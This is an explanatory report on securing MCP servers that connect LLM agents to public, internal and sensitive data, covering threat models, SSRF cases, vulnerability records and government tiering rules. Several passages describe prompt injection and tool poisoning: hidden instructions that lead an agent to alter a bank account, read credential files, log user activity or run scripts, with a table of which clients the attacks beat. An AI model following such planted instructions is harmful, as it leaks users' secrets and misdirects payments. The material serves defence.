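# Security controls for servers that connect LLM agents to public, internal and sensitive data

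## What a tool-integration server does

A large language model (LLM) generates text and cannot, on its own, open a file, query a database or change a record. An LLM agent is an application that lets a model do these things indirectly. The model writes a request for an action, ordinary software performs it and returns the result, and the model then writes another request or an answer. A tool-integration server (a "server" in this report) is the program that performs the actions. It offers the agent a set of named operations, called tools, runs the ones the agent calls and returns the results.

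The server, unlike the model, usually holds the password or key to the data, so it is the natural place for security controls such as checking who is calling, limiting what a call can reach and recording what happened. How many controls a server needs depends largely on the data behind it. A server for welfare records can run almost the same code as one for published statistics, but a mistake in the welfare server can expose somebody's income or stop a payment.

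Most tool-integration servers now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for how AI applications call external tools and read external data. MCP is the main example in this report because most of the available evidence is about it.

### From a question to the database and back

Suppose a user asks a chat application for last year's unemployment rate in the north of the country, and the national statistics office runs a server with the figures. The chat application is the host in the official overview by Model Context Protocol (2026). It runs the conversation, passes text to the model and controls the connections to servers. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that exchanges messages only with that server.

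Before the model can use any tool, the client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with each tool's name, a plain-language description, and an input schema that specifies the tool's arguments and their types. The host merges the lists from all its servers and gives the combined list to the model. The descriptions matter more than software documentation usually does, because the model uses them to choose tools and whoever built the server wrote them.

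Given the question and the list, the model generates a call: the name of a tool and a value for each argument. The host intercepts the call and routes it to the right client, which sends the server a message like this one:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_statistic",
    "arguments": {
      "table": "unemployment_rate",
      "region": "North",
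      "year": 2025
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The `name` must exactly match a tool from the list, and the `id` lets the client pair the reply with the request. The `_meta` field gives the protocol version and the optional features the client supports, of which there are none here. The server checks the arguments, builds a database query from them and runs it under the server's own database account. It replies with a line of text, such as "Unemployment rate, North, 2025: 5.2%", which the host adds to the model's context, the text the model works from. The model then writes a sentence for the user, who may have noticed only a short pause.

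The tool call a server receives does not contain the user's question. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states as a design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The conversation history stays with the host. This is good for the user's privacy, but the server cannot compare a call with what the user wanted. The separation is also incomplete, because the model composes the call's arguments and can include anything in its context, including a result from another server.

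Clients should normally include their name and version in the message, but any program can write any name there, so a server that requires proof of identity has to get it another way.

A tool with three narrow arguments leaves little room for harm, but the same format also works for a tool that accepts any database command. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) includes an example in which a tool named `execute_sql` receives a query for the entire table of users. MCP sets the format of the call, and whoever builds the server decides what the tool can do. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), tools are "model-controlled" by design, so a model can call one without a person initiating the call. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but that advice is for the makers of host applications, and the server cannot verify that they followed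 it.

Besides tools, servers can offer resources (data such as a file or a database schema) and prompts (reusable templates), and they can ask the user a question during a call. They can also ship skills, which are instructions for the model. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced a public beta of this feature in Claude in November 2026. Much of this material ends up in the model's context, as tool descriptions and results do.

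### Local and remote servers

A local server runs as a process on the user's machine. The client launches it and exchanges messages with it, one per line, over standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives to every process. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) defines this arrangement. Such a server typically has one client and needs no network port. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), it should take its credentials from its environment, in practice often from variables that the host application sets when it starts the process. Unless someone restricts it, the process has all of the user's access, including to files and often to saved logins.

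A remote server runs as an independent process, usually on somebody else's infrastructure, and accepts requests from many clients at one HTTP address. Anyone who can reach the address can send a request, so a server with anything to protect must identify its callers. Callers commonly present either a static API key or an access token. A static API key is a long-lived secret string that gives access to anyone who has it until somebody revokes it. An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, that an authorization service issues for specific permissions and, when properly bound, for one specific server. MCP recommends obtaining tokens through OAuth, a family of standards that lets a user authorize a program to act for them without giving it their password. A server that follows MCP's authorization rules must reject any token issued for a different server.

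Those rules are optional, however, so a server that lets everyone in still conforms to MCP. That design is reasonable for open statistics, but if a server gives access to anything confidential, its support for MCP is not evidence that it checks logins.

The words "local" and "remote" describe where the server program runs, not where the data is. A local server can hold a key to an online service and fetch all its data from there. A local server can also accept requests over HTTP. In that case, Model Context Protocol recommends that it listen only on the machine's internal address and requires it to check the `Origin` header, which identifies the website behind a browser's request. Without these precautions, an attacker's web page could send calls to the server through the user's browser. A remote server does not have to be reachable from the public internet. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28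 to Claude* (2026) describes a research preview of tunnels that connect Claude to servers inside a private network.

### MCP from 2024 to the revision of July 2026

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic, which released it as open source on 25 November 2024. They wanted to avoid building a custom connector for every new data source. Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, listed ready-made servers for several systems, including Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and Postgres. The same day, the software developer Willison (2024) noted that in the first working version, the Claude Desktop app ran servers as processes and communicated with them over standard input and output. With one user on one machine, a server has little need to check who is calling it. The March 2025 specification added authorization and the HTTP transport that remote servers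 use today.

The project adopted formal governance in July 2025, with a process through which anyone can propose changes. In December 2025, Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had set up inside the non-profit Linux Foundation. The maintainers kept their existing way of making decisions. By October 2026, the foundation had 305 member organisations (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

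At the time of the donation, Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 10,000 active public servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of the Python and TypeScript development kits, the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. A year later, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, reported more than 700 million downloads in 30 days across five programming languages, and 5 billion in total. Downloads are a poor measure of use because automated builds fetch the same library repeatedly. Tool calls are a better measure, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level. None of these figures separates servers by the kind of data they can reach, so they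 don't show how many calls involve confidential data.

The current revision of the specification, dated 28 July 2026, removed protocol-level sessions. Under earlier revisions, the client and server began with a handshake to agree on the protocol version and their capabilities. A remote server could also issue a session identifier, which the client repeated on later requests. This tied the client to the copy of the server that held the session, unless the copies shared storage. Now every request carries the version and capabilities, so any copy can answer it. Model Context Protocol (2026) cites reliability and scale as the reasons for the change in its release announcement.

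Under the revision, a server can no longer check a caller once and then rely on an MCP session. On a protected remote server, every HTTP request must carry the credential. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a half-finished form, gives the model an identifier to send back. The revision also requires HTTP requests to name the method and the tool in their headers, so that a gateway, a checkpoint in front of one or more servers, can route or block calls without parsing the message body. The server must then compare the headers with the body, because otherwise a caller could get past the gateway by naming a harmless tool in the headers and a different one in the body.

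Old and new versions will run side by side for some time. Features deprecated in the July revision, including the protocol's own logging, will keep working for at least twelve months, and the specification explains how a new client can fall back to the old handshake when it connects to an older server. A server described only as "an MCP server" in December 2026 may therefore use either version.

### Three example servers

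Three invented servers cover the range of data that matters here.

Server A belongs to the national statistics office in the earlier example. It offers read-only tools for tables of employment, prices and population, which anyone may call without logging in. It is a public-data server, meaning that it can reach only data anyone may read and holds no credential that gives access to any other data. It would not qualify if its database account could also read the individual survey returns from which the office compiles its tables, even if no tool had ever returned such a record.

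Server B searches a company's internal documents, such as project plans, meeting notes, contracts and staff policies. Its one tool takes a search phrase and returns matching passages. Server B is an internal-data server because it can reach data meant for the organisation's own staff. Some documents are restricted to certain employees. Many people can add to the collection, so the tool may return text that nobody has reviewed.

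Server C gives caseworkers at a public agency access to benefit-case records, which include names, incomes, health details and bank accounts. It is therefore a sensitive-data server, meaning one that can reach personal, confidential or regulated data. One of its tools reads case records and another changes them, for instance by entering a new bank account. A bad call to the second tool can send a claimant's money to the wrong account even if no data is disclosed.

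### Why operators and consumers face different risks

The operator is whoever runs a server, and the consumer is the person or organisation whose agent connects to it. Each controls a different part of the system and can see little of the other's. The operator of server C writes the tools and sets the limits of the database account, but sees only isolated calls. It does not know the conversation behind them, and usually does not know which model produced them. A consumer of server A can read the whole conversation but cannot inspect the code that handles the calls or find out what happens to the arguments.

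The specification divides the security work between servers and clients. Servers must validate their inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. Clients should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, and should show the user a call's arguments before sending them, to prevent data leaks. In technical standards, "must" states a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a server operator cannot assume that a person has reviewed a call before it arrives.

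The difference is clearest with prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. This works because a model receives instructions and data both as text and does not reliably tell them apart. Suppose a caseworker's agent reads an email with hidden instructions to change the bank account on a case. The agent's call to server C carries the caseworker's valid token and well-formed arguments, so authentication correctly identifies the caseworker and does not stop the change. The agency, as operator, is responsible for the result, but a claimant, who is neither operator nor consumer, loses the money.

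With server A, by contrast, the risk falls mostly on the consumer. The statistics office has no secrets behind its server, though it still has to keep the figures correct and the service running. Even though the data is public, a consumer may have a lot to lose if the agent that looks up unemployment rates also has access to the company's mail and somebody has tampered with the text that the server returns.

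One party can also be both operator and consumer. The company that runs server B is usually its own consumer, since its employees' agents call the server. With a local server, the user often holds both roles and runs a stranger's program with access to the user's files.

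## Threats to public-data and sensitive-data servers

A server that holds only public data can still be a target. Its data cannot be leaked, but an attacker may want its keys, access to the network it runs in, or influence over the agents that call it.

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they could harm and how. An operator can build one by listing the things worth protecting and the possible attackers, then considering how each attacker could harm each thing. The operator can then identify which threats depend on the data being sensitive by asking whether each threat would disappear if the data were public.

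### What attackers can harm

An attacker can read data without permission or change it. These threats need separate responses because tampering is harmful even when the data is public. Server A's unemployment figures are public, so reading them does no harm, but a false figure can mislead anyone who relies on the statistics office.

An attacker can target the server's credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that it stores, receives from callers or can obtain from the machine it runs on. Another target is the server's network position, meaning its ability to connect to addresses that an outsider cannot reach, such as a database behind the office's firewall. The agent's context is also a target because the server's results and tool descriptions enter it. An attacker can also use up the server's computing capacity, which costs money.

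### Who attacks

An anonymous caller can send requests to any remote server that does not check logins. A logged-in user may try to do more than the operator intended, like an employee who searches server B for other people's salary reviews. An attacker can also plant text in a document, web page or database entry and wait for the server to return it to an agent, and may never contact the server directly. A dishonest publisher writes a server or takes over an existing one, and so controls its code and tool descriptions. A token thief holds someone else's credential.

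*Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) lists malicious developers, insiders and people who tamper with installers or updates among the attackers on MCP. It also covers unintended harm, such as when a tool with overly broad access puts private information into the model's context or a log. A threat model that covers only attackers misses these accidents, so operators should include them.

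### Which threats remain when the data is public

For the table, suppose an operator publishes the data and lets anyone call the tools that read it, but keeps the same code, machine, network and keys.

| Attacker | Data | Credentials | Network position | Agent's context | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous caller | Reading: removed. Tampering through a flaw: remains | Remains: a forged request can fetch the machine's cloud keys | Remains: forged requests can reach internal systems | Remains if the caller can alter what others receive | Remains: floods of calls or costly queries |
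| Logged-in user | Reading other people's records: removed. Misusing a right to edit: remains | Remains: same route as an anonymous caller | Remains: same route as an anonymous caller | Remains if the user can add or edit content | Remains, though the operator can block the account |
| Author of returned content | Leaking the server's data: removed. False content: remains | Remains: hidden instructions can make an agent hand over keys it can read | Remains: hidden instructions can put an internal address into a call | Remains: this is the main target | Remains: hidden instructions can set off repeated calls |
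| Dishonest publisher | Leaking the server's data: removed. False content: remains | Remains: a local server can often read the user's saved logins | Remains: a local server runs inside the consumer's network | Remains: tool poisoning | Remains: the code can use the consumer's machine |
| Token thief | Reading: removed. Tampering: remains if the token allows edits | Remains if another service accepts the token | Removed: the token adds nothing to what an anonymous caller can do | Remains if the token allows edits | Remains: the thief can use up the owner's quota |

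Making data public mainly reduces the risks from data disclosure and stolen tokens. It can make other threats worse, because people who previously could not call the server can now send it forged requests or flood it with traffic.

The same flaw can do more harm on a server that holds sensitive data. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) summarises five advisories that the MCP project published on 20 October 2026 for its official TypeScript development kit. One flaw could deliver one client's replies to another client. On server A, a stranger would receive an unemployment figure that someone else requested, which is confusing but reveals little. On server C, the stranger could receive a claimant's health details. Another flaw let servers accept access tokens issued for a different service. This matters little on a server that anyone may call, but on server C the token check keeps strangers out.

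The consumer's own credentials are at risk even when a server holds only public data. According to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), a malicious server could redirect a login exchange in the official Python SDK and capture the credentials. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) describes a flaw in a coding agent that let a malicious server run code on a developer's Windows machine when sign-in began. Developers have fixed both flaws, and neither attack required the server to hold valuable data. An earlier flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects clients to remote servers, also let malicious servers run commands on users' machines. According to Shen, Toyoda and Leung's *MCP-38* (2026), it affected hundreds of thousands of developer environments.

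A server can also make a stolen token more useful to a thief. The security consultancy Bishop Fox describes token passthrough, in which a server accepts a token without checking which service it is for and passes it to another service. The thief may then get into that second service through a server whose own data is public.

### How server-side request forgery works

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server send a network request to an address the attacker chooses. For example, the statistics office might give server A a new tool that downloads a table from a web address. The model puts the address in the call's arguments, and the server connects to it and returns the content to the agent. If the server connects to any address it receives, a caller can supply one that works only from inside the office's network. The internal system at that address receives a request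 from a machine behind the firewall and answers it, and the server passes the answer to the caller.

An attacker can make the request through an honest user's agent. Instructions hidden in a web page can cause the model to write the address into an otherwise ordinary call.

*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) lists the usual destinations, including other systems on the internal network and programs that accept connections only from their own machine. The most valuable is often the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where a cloud machine looks up its settings and, in many cases, temporary keys. Anyone who obtains those keys can use everything the operator has allowed the machine to use.

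A public-data server can endanger private data if its machine can obtain a key to the storage that holds individual survey returns. A server with that access no longer counts as a public-data server.

A list of forbidden addresses is not enough on its own, because an allowed address can redirect the server to a forbidden one. In DNS rebinding, the attacker's domain name resolves to a harmless address when the server checks it and to an internal address when the server connects, so the server has to check the address at the moment of connection.

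Syed's text is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and is not a standard. Its account of SSRF is sound, but its statement that MCP has no binding security requirements is too strong, because the MCP specification has rules on input validation and access control.

### The SSRF cases of 2026

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, the independent researcher who wrote the draft, argued in May 2026 that the flaw was structural. He predicted that, if so, teams that shared no code or owner would all produce it. In October he wrote that five organisations had fixed it after his reports: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia, and DINUM, the French government's digital directorate. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the five cases. A published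 advisory supports the Google case, but the other four rest on Mohiuddin's account.

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases connects agents to databases and other data sources. NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw in versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. The toolbox cleaned up the parameters it received but followed any redirect without checking where it led. An attacker, or hidden instructions in data, could therefore supply a path that sent the toolbox's request to an internal system. According to Stanciuc, Google's fix added lists of allowed and blocked addresses and protection against DNS rebinding. OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* describes a second SSRF flaw in versions 0.19.1 to 1.4.0.

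Google rated the first flaw 8.0 out of 10, or "high". The full record, MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), credits Mohiuddin with finding it and indicates that an attacker doesn't need to log in. As of 31 July, the record's assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation.

The flaw's score is 8.0 whether the toolbox provides access to published statistics or benefit records, because the score reflects general properties of the flaw and not the data behind a particular installation. Google set the score's component for harm to other systems to "none", although in the flaw's description the toolbox sends unauthorized requests to internal systems.

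Mohiuddin reports that JPMorgan's flaw was in a documentation-search server in the bank's open-source repository. Two of the server's tools fetched content. One checked the address against a list of allowed domains, but the other fetched any address the caller supplied. JPMorgan introduced the flaw when it adapted the component from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched a caller's address. Mohiuddin rates the flaw as medium severity and writes that JPMorgan confirmed and fixed it. He also reports that Weaviate restricted the endpoint settings of its Google module to Google's own hosts, and that Tangerang fixed a flaw of this type too. According to Mohiuddin, five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still have open findings.

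DINUM's server is the closest to server A. It gives agents access to France's national open-data platform. According to data.gouv.fr, it needs no API key and its tools are read-only. data.gouv.fr's *Changelog* (2025) records that in November 2025 the developers removed a tool for creating datasets, which had needed a key. A day earlier, they had released a tool that downloads and parses files. Dropping the key removed one target for attackers, but the server could still make outbound requests, and Mohiuddin reports that it fetched URLs that others supplied.

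The evidence is better for a different open-data server, whose flaw is documented in official records. CKAN is open-source software for data portals, and the CKAN MCP Server lets agents search them. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-33060 Detail*, the server's tools accepted any address as a portal's address before version 0.4.85. Although the server was built to query open data, hidden instructions could therefore direct it to the internal network or to the cloud machine's keys.

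OSV's *CVE-2026-53509* (2026) describes a way around the first fix, which filtered out internal addresses. The bypass is rated 5.7. The server checked only the text of the host name, and the filter missed `ip6-localhost`, another name for the server's own machine. Version 0.4.106 blocks that name and one more. If that is the whole fix, the server still doesn't check which address a name resolves to, so an attacker's own domain name pointing to an internal address might get through.

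These cases show that the flaw recurs but not how common it is, because Mohiuddin was looking for it and develops a scanner that detects it. BlueRock, a security vendor, analysed more than 7,000 MCP servers and found a similar exposure in 36.7% of them. CloudTweaks (2026) points out that this figure covers one SSRF pattern in one collection of servers and is not an industry-wide rate.

New cases are still appearing. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026), published on 2 December, describes an SSRF flaw in mcp-fetch-server, rated 9.2, with no known exploitation. The flaw is in the functions that validate the web address and the network address behind it, so the developers had anticipated the danger but did not fully prevent it.

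### Tool poisoning

Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a server's descriptions of its tools. It threatens the consumers of any server, because the model reads the descriptions before it calls a tool. A server that only adds numbers can carry malicious instructions as easily as one that reads benefit records. A publisher can include them from the start or add them in a later version.

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares how seven client applications handled the attack in November 2025. The researchers connected each client to a malicious server on an isolated machine, made a harmless request, such as adding two numbers, and recorded the result. In one attack, the description of the addition tool told the model to read files with credentials first and pass their contents in an extra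 argument. In another, a tool claimed priority over all others so that it could log the user's requests and tool calls. A third attack tried to show the user a disguised link, and a fourth tried to make the client download and run a script.

| Client | Reading secret files | Logging activity | Disguised link | Running a script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Stopped | Partial | Stopped | Stopped |
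| Cursor | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Cline | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Succeeded |
| Continue | Stopped | Stopped | Partial | Stopped |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Claude Code | Partial | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Stopped | Partial |

The rate of full success was 0% in five clients, 25% in Cline and 100% in Cursor. "Partial" means that the attack went ahead with warnings or limitations. No client completely stopped all four attacks. Each client was tested against only four attacks, so one different result would change its rate by 25 points.

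The logging attack gets around MCP's separation of servers from the conversation and from each other. In Cursor, the model followed the poisoned description and passed along the user's requests and the names of the tools it called. Asking the user to approve each call may not stop the attack either. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every argument, but users had to scroll sideways to see long values in full, so stolen text could be out of view.

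Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but their design cannot establish this because the clients did not all run the same model. Most ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Gemini CLI ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, Langflow ran Claude Opus 4, and Cursor used several models under its default setting. The three clients that fully blocked the file-reading attack did so because the model refused. The products and models are also a year old, so the table is poor guidance for choosing a client now. It does show that an operator cannot assume the client will catch a poisoned description.

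The comparison does not show how often consumers encounter such servers. Huang and colleagues summarise a study by Hasan and colleagues, which examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers and found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% and ordinary security vulnerabilities in 7.2%.

### Data sensitivity in the published taxonomies

A taxonomy lists threats, but an operator also needs to know which ones matter for a given server. Huang and colleagues offer the most explicit ranking. They sorted 57 threats with STRIDE, a Microsoft scheme whose classes are spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action because no adequate record exists), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They then scored each threat from 0 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, and added the five scores. Prompt injection received the maximum of 50 and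 tool poisoning 46.5.

The researchers assigned these scores from their own understanding and an existing list of MCP vulnerabilities. They do not measure how often attacks happen or the losses they cause. The damage scale is a particular problem here because none of its steps covers sensitive data. It gives 5 points for disclosure of information, 8 or 9 for exposure of non-sensitive data, and 10 for destroyed data or an unavailable system.

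Some of these scores are misleading for particular servers. Exposing one customer's data to another scores 15 points ("medium"), but on server C a leak between users could be among the worst outcomes. Access without a login scores 44 points ("critical"), but the French open-data server allows it on purpose. None of the 57 entries mentions SSRF, the flaw that put the CKAN server's cloud keys at risk.

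Gaire and colleagues separate deliberate attacks from unintended harm and divide both into effects on integrity, confidentiality and availability. This division is useful for a public-data server because making data public affects only some of the confidentiality threats, which include stolen tokens as well as leaked data. They do not give a threat more weight when the data is more sensitive.

Shen and colleagues list 38 threats, including only those that someone has carried out in a laboratory or in real use. In one, text in public GitHub repositories led an agent to leak private ones. They group the threats by the remedy each needs, such as checking tool descriptions, isolating untrusted content or monitoring data flows. They put SSRF under identity, trust and supply chain because it is a conventional web flaw that calls for secure coding. The grouping helps an operator assign the work,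 but it doesn't rank threats by what an attacker could reach.

An operator who starts from any of these lists has to add the sensitivity of the data and assess the server's keys and network position separately. A rating of the CKAN server based only on its data would have been low and would have left out the cloud keys.

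## Deciding how much control a server needs

An organisation that uses dozens of servers cannot design a separate set of controls for each. It can instead define a few control tiers, each with one set of security requirements, and assign every server to a tier. A wrong assignment can be harmful. For example, if a reviewer puts a server that can reach benefit records in the tier for open statistics, strangers may be able to call it without logging in.

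It is safer to decide how much control a server needs from what it can do than from what its builder intends it to return, because an attacker can use everything the server is able to do. The decision should take into account the most sensitive thing the server can reach, what it can change, where it runs and who operates it.

### A procedure for classifying a server

MCP has no field in which a server declares what class of data it may handle, as *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out, so a reviewer has to collect the facts. Microsoft's *Define MCP Server and Tool Approval Policy* recommends judging a server by the data it accesses, the actions it can perform, its calls to external systems and its source. A reviewer can turn those criteria into five steps:

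1. List every credential the server holds or can obtain from its machine, and everything each credential opens. For a local server, include the user's own files and saved logins. The most sensitive item on the list sets the server's data class.
2. Check what the server can change by looking at the permissions of its accounts. Note separately whether it can edit records and whether it can delete tables or grant permissions.
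3. Find out where the program runs, who can connect to it and which outside addresses it contacts.
4. Identify who wrote the code, who runs it and who can change it without asking.
5. Assign the tier that fits the worst answer, and treat anything unknown as the worst case. Record the evidence, and repeat the steps when an answer changes.

The first step needs a scale of sensitivity. *Data Classification Policy* (Rogers and Silva, 2024) defines Maryland's four levels as public, protected, confidential and restricted. Level 2 (protected) covers material for internal use, including draft statistics. Level 3 (confidential) covers data that the law protects, such as health, financial and personnel records. Level 4 (restricted) includes federal tax information and criminal justice records, and disclosing it may lead to criminal charges. On this scale, unemployment figures are Level 2 until their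 release. Rogers and Silva also warn that separate pieces of data may identify a person when combined, so a server that reaches two databases may need a higher level than either database.

For the second step, permissions are a better guide than tool names because the setup material for many servers specifies more access than they need. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of 254 public MCP servers for SQL databases. It sorted database operations into reading, writing and administration, then compared the permissions in each server's setup material with the operations in its code. For 81.5% of the servers, the setup material specified a higher class of access than the code used. The setup material for 47 servers explicitly listed administrator rights or all privileges, although 31 of those servers only read and inserted records. A careful operator may grant less, but one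 who follows the instructions will run a server that can do much more than its tools suggest.

Tool descriptions are not reliable evidence either. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used an LLM-based checker to compare descriptions with code in 2,214 servers. It flagged 9.93% of 19,200 tools, and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. On 400 real tools that the researchers had checked by hand, 96% of the checker's flags were correct. The most common mismatch was a description that included features missing from the code. This becomes a security problem when the missing feature is a safeguard. For example, one tool was described as running SQL queries "safely", but its code ran any command and saved the changes.

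MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only, but the label is only a hint, and a tool labelled read-only can still delete files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) surveyed 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official MCP registry in July 2026 and found that 26% had none of the four standard behaviour labels. The share rose to 47.2% when the survey excluded one publisher, which accounted for 45% of the tools and had labelled all of them.

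The fourth step affects how much a reviewer can verify. A company can read the code of a server it built, but it may have only documentation and a contract for a vendor's remote server. Microsoft therefore recommends a code and architecture review for custom servers and a vendor risk assessment for third-party ones.

### The NSA's data zones

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a guide that the US National Security Agency published in May 2026, recommends aligning tools with "data classification zones". Tools for public datasets, such as weather data, can form one group. An organisation should explicitly control access to tools for sensitive or regulated data, such as health or financial records, and keep them separate.

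The guide also gives an example of how a server can end up in the wrong zone. A developer deploys a simple server with no restrictions that returns the weather for a location. Someone later repurposes it to process sensitive data, such as information about the users or assets at that location. The server's name and most of its code may be unchanged, and anyone who could get a forecast from it may now be able to get the sensitive data.

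The NSA warns that a server that users already trust can often gain new capabilities or data access without anyone's approval. A reviewer who classified the server only once, by its purpose, would miss this change. One practical safeguard is to require a new classification whenever somebody gives a server another credential or data source.

The NSA advises always preferring a local instance of the server for private data, to reduce the risk of leaks. "Local" could mean a process on the user's machine or a server on the organisation's own infrastructure, and the latter suits server C better. If every caseworker ran a copy, each laptop would need access to the case database, and the agency would have to collect logs from all of them. Neither arrangement guarantees that the records stay within the agency, because the server sends its results to the model, which may run on another company's computers.

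### Maryland's three authentication tiers

Maryland's Department of Information Technology has rules that put each server in a tier. It issued a guidance card in May 2026 and revised it on 8 September. *MCP Server Security* (Bhatt, 2026) sets out the revised rules, version 2.0, for state employees and contractors who use MCP with the state's systems, data or devices. The department's Office of Security Management must approve every server and assign its tier, and staff and agencies cannot choose one.

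| | Tier 1: local only | Tier 2: remote and read-only | Tier 3: enterprise and write-capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which servers | Use only standard input and output, open no network port and call no remote data source | Accept network connections, and every tool has an explicit read-only designation | Have at least one tool without that designation, or process Level 3 or 4 data |
| Authentication | None | OAuth preferred; a managed API key if the vendor does not support OAuth | OAuth, without exception |
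| Static keys | Not applicable | Allowed under conditions | Disqualify the server |
| Logs of tool calls | Local; need not resist tampering | Central and tamper-resistant | Central and tamper-resistant |
| What triggers a new review | Any new network-facing capability | Any new tool that is not read-only | Nothing: this is the top tier |

Here, "read-only" excludes any tool that creates, modifies, deletes, sends, approves or exports anything. A tool that emails a report is therefore not read-only, even if it changes no record.

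A Tier 2 server may use a static key only if each user has their own key, an approved secrets manager stores it and a tamper-resistant log records its use. The state must also restrict which network addresses can use the key, where feasible, or make the key expire within 30 days. Elsewhere, the card requires 30-day rotation for all Tier 2 keys. The office reviews the exception every year, and the exception lapses if the vendor has since added OAuth.

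A server goes into Tier 3 if the office cannot conclusively verify that its tools are read-only, for example because the vendor has not labelled them or testing did not settle the question. The agency or vendor that wants the server must supply the evidence. A local server that contacts any remote service no longer qualifies for Tier 1, and its new tier depends on what the connection can do and what data it carries.

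Bhatt justifies the ban on static keys in Tier 3 with the "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker tricks a program into misusing rights that the attacker lacks. Bhatt argues that if a static key is stolen, no one can distinguish legitimate use from the attacker's, and that the damage on a server with write access is irreversible. The first point also applies to stolen access tokens. The better argument for tokens is that their short life and narrow permissions limit what a thief can do.

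The definitions also overlap. A local server that edits files fits Tier 1 because it uses only local transport, and Tier 3 because it has a tool that can write. The review trigger for Tier 1 mentions only network capabilities, which suggests that Tier 1 allows local editing, but the Tier 3 definition covers "any server" with a write tool. An organisation that copies the scheme should decide which rule takes priority.

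### What Maryland changed after May

The original card, Maryland DoIT's *MCP Server Security*, required every server to support OAuth 2.1 or an equivalent and disqualified any that used static keys. It also required tamper-resistant logs for every server.

That rule suited local servers poorly because they have no remote callers to log in. It also greatly reduced the choice of servers. Both versions of the card cite a count of 5,200 open-source MCP servers, of which 53% relied on static API keys and only 8.5% used OAuth. The revision makes some of the servers that use keys eligible, provided they are read-only and process no confidential or restricted data.

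The revised card omits a table from the original that set conditions for each level of data. Level 1 data needed only the standard review and an approved server, and Level 2 data also needed audit logging. For Level 3, agencies had to carry out an AI risk assessment and have a person oversee any action by an agent. For Level 4, the head of the agency had to give written authorization. The revised card still prohibits staff from processing Level 3 or 4 data without explicit authorization and an approved configuration.

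### Defra's rules in the UK

The UK's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) applies one set of rules to every server. Defra's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* allows MCP only in designated trial projects, with written approval from the project architect and the department's AI team. These projects may connect only to the vendor-provided servers in the trial. They must use OAuth instead of personal access tokens (static keys that users create for their own accounts) and keep sensitive, personal and confidential data out of prompts and MCP context. A person must review each tool call before it runs.

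Defra grades data and AI tools instead of servers. Its *Using data with AI* allows public data in any type of AI tool. Staff may put OFFICIAL data, the class for routine government work, into a public chatbot only with model training and chat history turned off. OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE data may go only into enterprise tools that run under Defra's own account, and SECRET data may not go into any AI tool. If the class is unclear, Defra's *Keeping data safe* tells staff to stop and ask the person responsible for the data. Maryland's default to Tier 3 applies when it is unclear what the server can do, and it lets the review continue on the worst assumption.

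Defra prefers remote servers hosted by vendors, citing in its longer guidance their central configuration, monitoring, built-in audit logs and vendor-managed patches. The NSA prefers local servers, but the two agencies are mostly advising on different data. Defra excludes personal and OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE data from MCP, and its trial connects agents to services such as GitHub and Jira. When a vendor already hosts the data, using its server exposes little more to it. Routing case records from an agency's own database through an outside company would create a new place for them to leak, so the NSA's advice is better for server C.

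### The three example servers under each scheme

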